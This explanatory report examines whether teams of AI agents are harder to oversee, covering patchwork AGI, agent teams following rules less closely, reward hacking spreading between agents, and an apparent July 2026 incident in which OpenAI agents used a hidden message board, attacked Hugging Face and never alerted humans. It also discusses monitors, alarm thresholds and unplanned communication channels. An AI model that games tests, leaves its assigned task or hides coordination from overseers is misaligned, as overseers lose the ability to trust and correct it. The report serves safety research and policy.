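A training run produces one model that an overseer can test, however many sites take part. A team of agents raises a different problem, because the behaviour that matters may come from how the agents work together. People who worry that chip controls make rivals' AI less controllable often conflate spreading the hardware over many places with dividing the work among many agents. Either can happen without the other, since a thousand agents can run in one building and a single model can serve its users from fifty buildings.

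| Arrangement | The developer | Its own government | A foreign state |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent at one site | Has one record to read | Can inspect the site | May see the building but not the work |
| Many agents at one site | Has many records to read and has to follow the messages between agents | Can inspect the site but needs help to interpret the records | Sees the same building as before |
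| Many agents at many sites | Has to collect the records first | Has more sites and companies to inspect | May not recognise the sites as one project |
| Copies of an open model run by strangers | Has no records | Has to find each operator | Has to find each operator, mostly outside its territory |

Dividing the work mainly makes oversight harder for the developer, while spreading the hardware mainly makes it harder for governments.

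### General ability without a single system to test

Most safety methods assume that a developer builds one powerful system, tests it and then decides whether to release it. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind question that assumption in *Distributional AGI Safety*. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can perform any task people routinely perform, may first appear in a network of agents, none of which has general ability alone. They call this the patchwork AGI hypothesis.

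In their example, a group of agents writes a financial report. One agent assigns the work, a second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures and a fourth runs code to analyse trends. The group can write the report even if no single agent could.

Part of the argument is that the strongest model is too expensive for most tasks, so buyers will send each job to the cheapest agent that can do it. Prices in 2026 fit this reasoning, since Claude Fable 5 costs about 57 times as much per output token as DeepSeek V4. Shared messaging standards also make it easier for agents from different companies to work together.

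A network of this kind has no release date. Its abilities might grow gradually, or jump when someone introduces a better program for assigning tasks. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest watching for groups that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information.

The large teams of agents that outsiders know most about look less like a patchwork. Moonshot's swarms consist largely of copies of one model, and about 95 per cent of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on the same model. The patchwork hypothesis may fit a future market in which many companies' agents hire one another. But the developer of a team of copies can assess the team by testing a single model, provided that tests of one copy predict how the team will behave.

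### Tests of one agent do not predict the team

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared teams with single agents on 12 tasks. The agents worked as either a business consultancy or a software company. The teams achieved the business goals better but followed the ethical rules that developers set for their models less closely. Judging from the transcripts, there were probably two causes. Agents with a narrow part of the task dropped rules that applied to the whole, and agents that followed the rules failed to correct those that didn't.

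A later study, *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), looked for ways to make teams of agents behave as well as single agents. It concludes that agents need to know the safety goals of the whole system and have the authority to act on them. For example, an agent writing advertisements may not know that another agent has found a defect in the product, or may know but have no power to delay the launch. According to the study, the difference between a team and a single agent on one task may not hold for others. A developer therefore has to test the team on the kind of work it will do.

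As Moonshot describes it, the score used to train the main agent in a Kimi swarm had no separate term for whether the sub-agents followed rules, so any tendency to follow them had to come from other training.

### How cheating spreads between agents

Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a fault in the grading. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether agents learn it from one another. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct program failed it. He told them not to get around the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not finish, so an honest agent had to accept failure or report the fault. Vaid registered the plans for all 17 experiments in advance and used 20,111 agents.

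When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams, agents could read a file of their teammates' programs, each labelled as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a cheating program labelled as accepted, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest programs.

To see what copying on this scale could do, suppose that 16 agents each have a 7 per cent chance of cheating and never see one another's work. On average about one of them cheats, and the chance that at least one does is

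1 − 0.93¹⁶ = 69 per cent

If one agent cheats and 94 per cent of the others copy it, about 15 of the 16 end up cheating.

However, the rise from 7 to 94 per cent exaggerates the effect of seeing a cheat. The agents in teams had also read a sentence saying the system accepted any code that passed the visible tests. When Vaid showed this sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. A later experiment gives a fairer comparison because Vaid chose how many accepted cheats each agent saw.

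| OpenAI model | Share that cheated with no accepted cheat in view | Share that cheated with one in view |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Copying cheats is therefore not inevitable, though Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied them far more often than an OpenAI model did. About 80 per cent of Vaid's agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, so most of the detailed results describe one model.

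Rejecting a cheat gave only partial protection. An AI reviewer turned down 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated anyway. Vaid argues that a rejected cheat still shows agents a method, even without the permission that an accepted one gives.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw unlabelled work from six neighbours. One agent in each network cheated from the start. Where honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents cheating rose from 11 to 30 per cent over the next three rounds. But when the networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In another experiment, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure fell from 70 to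 39 per cent. Starting with fresh agents may therefore prevent much of the cheating that would otherwise carry over to new problems.

The main weakness of the experiments is that an honest program could never be accepted. In an ordinary software project, agents would see plenty of honest work accepted. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

A Google DeepMind study suggests that cheating can start and spread without a planted example. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, one agent working on mathematical proofs found a flaw in the program that checked them. The system automatically added accepted proofs to a shared library, and other agents searching it for good techniques found false proofs. The agents then "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

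### What OpenAI's agents did in July 2026

The largest known case began on 8 July, when OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym, intending to keep them isolated from one another. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs cannot be broken in the intended way. Some of the agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave messages for one another through shared software.

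METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what followed. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, to OpenAI for six days. They studied more than 70,000 messages and files, along with about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning.

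About 1,200 agents used the unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most seem to have been trying to learn how the test was scored. They divided the work and developed rules for assigning tasks and vetoing plans. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active.

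Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. METR found three to six agents that considered alerting a human or reporting the activity outside the group, but none that tried. Some treated the message board as the authority to report to. One researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they accepted instructions from strangers. METR did not investigate this possibility.

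Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* urges caution about how strongly the behaviour spread. Agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so those that found it may have been unusually easy to recruit. The 1,200 were also a small fraction of the agents OpenAI had launched. Vaid's experiments avoid the selection problem because it was random which agents saw a cheat, but their tasks were much simpler.

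METR's investigation had other limits. OpenAI chose the dates, agreed the seven questions with METR and could remove confidential details from the report. The investigators could not run the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it after the attack. The three had far too much material to read, so they gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had supplied about 5 per cent of the agents. The model made mistakes and sometimes described malicious actions too charitably. METR found no sign that it had lied but could not rule this out.

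The findings that support the main conclusions are less vulnerable to this problem, because the messages still exist and OpenAI also says the attack took place. The claim that no agent tried to alert a human depends more on automated searches.

Other evidence suggests that AI investigators miss a great deal. *How good are slop-vestigators?* tested whether models could reproduce an investigation into OpenAI agents that had communicated through an online wiki. The best models recovered up to 51 per cent of the findings. More time and stronger models improved the results.

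### Why a team may be easier to oversee

Agents that exchange messages in words leave evidence that a single model's internal calculations do not. METR traced a random sample of 100 messages and concluded that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the board's activity. Researchers still cannot read a single model's reasons directly from its weights, and Vaid points out that its written reasoning may leave out the real causes of its behaviour.

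Agents can also restrain one another. In the OpenAI case, one agent asked the group whether it should email a researcher for access to private data. Another vetoed the idea, and the first agent dropped it. In one of Vaid's experiments, where the system did not label work as accepted, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning from an honest agent cut this to 12, and two warnings cut it to two. Warnings worked much less well once the system had labelled the cheat as accepted. In another experiment, 82 per cent of agents still cheated after a warning when the cheat had this label, compared with 20 per cent when it had none. Vaid therefore recommends that systems accept work only after it passes hidden tests.

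Tomašev and colleagues think that a network of agents may even be easier to govern than a single AGI, because overseers can regulate what the agents exchange. They propose four layers of safeguards, hoping that one layer will catch what another misses.

| Layer | Examples | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of the market in which agents trade | Controlled links to the outside world, identities tied to legal owners, automatic pauses, deposits that agents lose if they misbehave | Every useful link is also a possible way out |
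| Standards for each agent | Resistance to manipulation, a reliable way to stop it | Careful agents may cost more and lose business to careless ones |
| Monitoring | Tracking of messages and computing power, trained human overseers, tools for reconstructing incidents | Agents may learn to stay just below a known alarm level |
| Outside regulation | Legal liability, insurance, international standards | Whoever captures the central infrastructure could disable the safeguards |

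The proposals suit a planned market better than a group of agents that become a team by accident. OpenAI already intended to isolate its agents and kept their transcripts, which are two of the proposed measures. The isolation failed because the agents shared software that nobody had designed as a channel between them. Rules about messages work only on channels that overseers know about, so a developer running thousands of supposedly separate copies has to plan for the possibility that they will communicate.

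Dividing permissions can still limit the damage. If one agent can read customer records but not send anything outside, and another can send messages but not read the records, neither can leak them alone. A single agent that does the whole job may need both permissions. The protection disappears if the two agents can pass data to each other freely.

Shen and colleagues compared how well teams and single agents behave, but no published study appears to have compared how well overseers can monitor them. A fair comparison would give both the same tasks, the same monitoring system and the same budget for reviewing records, and count the violations that the monitor missed. The evidence that teams behave worse on some tasks is stronger than the evidence that they are harder to monitor. Teams produce more evidence than a single agent does, but a developer has to find it, connect it and pay to analyze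 it. METR used about $400,000 of computing credits, roughly $300 per transcript, to analyze one week of activity.

### Models running in many places

METR could reconstruct the attack because OpenAI had launched all the agents and held their records. If the same agents had run on several rented clouds, each cloud company would have seen only some of the requests, and someone would have had to recognise that the requests were part of one attack. If strangers had run them on copies of an open model, perhaps nobody would have held a complete record.

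In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) argues that governments have paid too little attention to inference. The European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations counts only training. Ansari gives the example of a capability that takes 10²⁶ training operations if the model answers in one pass, but only 10²⁴ if it makes many attempts or reasons for longer. The second model could do the same work with a tenth of the training operations set by the European threshold. A team of agents also uses more computing power after training, so the threshold would not count that either.

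Cloud companies could check their customers, but inference is harder to police than training. In a large training run, one customer uses many chips for weeks. Inference consists of a huge number of small requests, many generated by other programs, and reading them raises privacy concerns.

Ansari assessed 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting inference. Major providers already use the basic technology for 15 of them, but none is adequate against a capable state that runs the models itself. A second assessor checked seven of the 20 readiness ratings and agreed exactly on five, so the individual ratings are approximate. The conclusion about states is more reliable, because a government that owns the machines can decide which records outsiders see.

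Open weights weaken these controls further, because retraining a model can defeat the controls built into it, as Ansari points out. Controls outside the model, such as a cloud company's right to cut off a customer, can survive retraining, but they work poorly for smaller models that people run on home computers without a cloud company.

### Safety rules and testing in China

Since August 2023, China has regulated AI services that generate text, images and other content. A company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the government before it offers the public a service that could influence public opinion. Much of the assessment concerns political content. The 2023 rules do not apply to companies that develop such systems without offering them to the Chinese public, so they would not obviously have covered an internal test like OpenAI's.

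Beijing therefore has considerable power over Chinese developers, but these rules do not address how agents go wrong together. A government that can inspect any laboratory could demand transcripts of agent teams, though its inspectors would still have too much material to read, as METR did.

Chinese laboratories have published much more about how they train their models than about how they test them for dangerous behaviour. Z.ai (then Zhipu) and other companies signed voluntary safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The British and American tests of K3's hacking ability reveal little about whether a swarm of K3 agents would follow rules on an ordinary job. K3's weights are public, so foreign researchers could repeat Vaid's experiments on it without Moonshot's permission.

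In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents. Agents that break out of a test could easily enter a company's systems in another country, and that country's government might mistake this for a deliberate attack. A quick message could prevent that mistake, but only if the developer has noticed what its agents are doing and tells its own government.

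### Whether denial makes cooperation harder

Chip controls are likely to reduce the size of Chinese developers' agent teams, which makes the agents easier to control, but also to make poor monitoring more tempting. A laboratory with fewer chips can run fewer agents at once, and OpenAI's incident involved more agents than a company without ample computing power could launch. But monitoring also takes computing power, and a company that has stopped accepting subscriptions because its clusters are full may be reluctant to use chips for reading transcripts.

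The chip controls could discourage companies from reporting accidents fully through an incident channel. A useful report would explain which model was involved, where it was running and what records exist. The American government says Moonshot used Nvidia chips that it could not legally import. A company in that position could not report an accident fully without giving Washington evidence against itself and its suppliers. The controls have also made China more suspicious of technical checks, as it showed when it questioned Nvidia about tracking the H20.

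The Cold War is evidence that an embargo need not prevent cooperation on safety. In 1987, the year the Toshiba-Kongsberg sale became public, Washington and Moscow signed a treaty that banned a class of nuclear missiles and let each side inspect the other's bases, while CoCom stayed in force. The comparison is imperfect because the Soviet Union had built the missiles itself, so declaring them did not expose its smugglers. The AI chips that inspectors would need to count include ones the United States is trying to withhold, so declaring those could reveal how they were obtained.

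The dialogue started despite the American controls, which Washington tightened two months later. Supporters of controls can also argue that China has more reason to negotiate limits while it is behind. But although a government may accept limits on AI under pressure, that pressure won't necessarily lead companies to report accidents, because a company reports its own mistakes only if it expects to suffer less by reporting them than by staying silent.

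One remedy would be to bar export-control officials from using information that a company reports through the incident channel. The American aviation safety reporting system gives pilots similar, though limited, protection when they report their own errors. The government would lose some evidence of smuggling, and companies might report violations to avoid enforcement. But the government might also learn about a runaway group of agents in time to warn the companies at risk.
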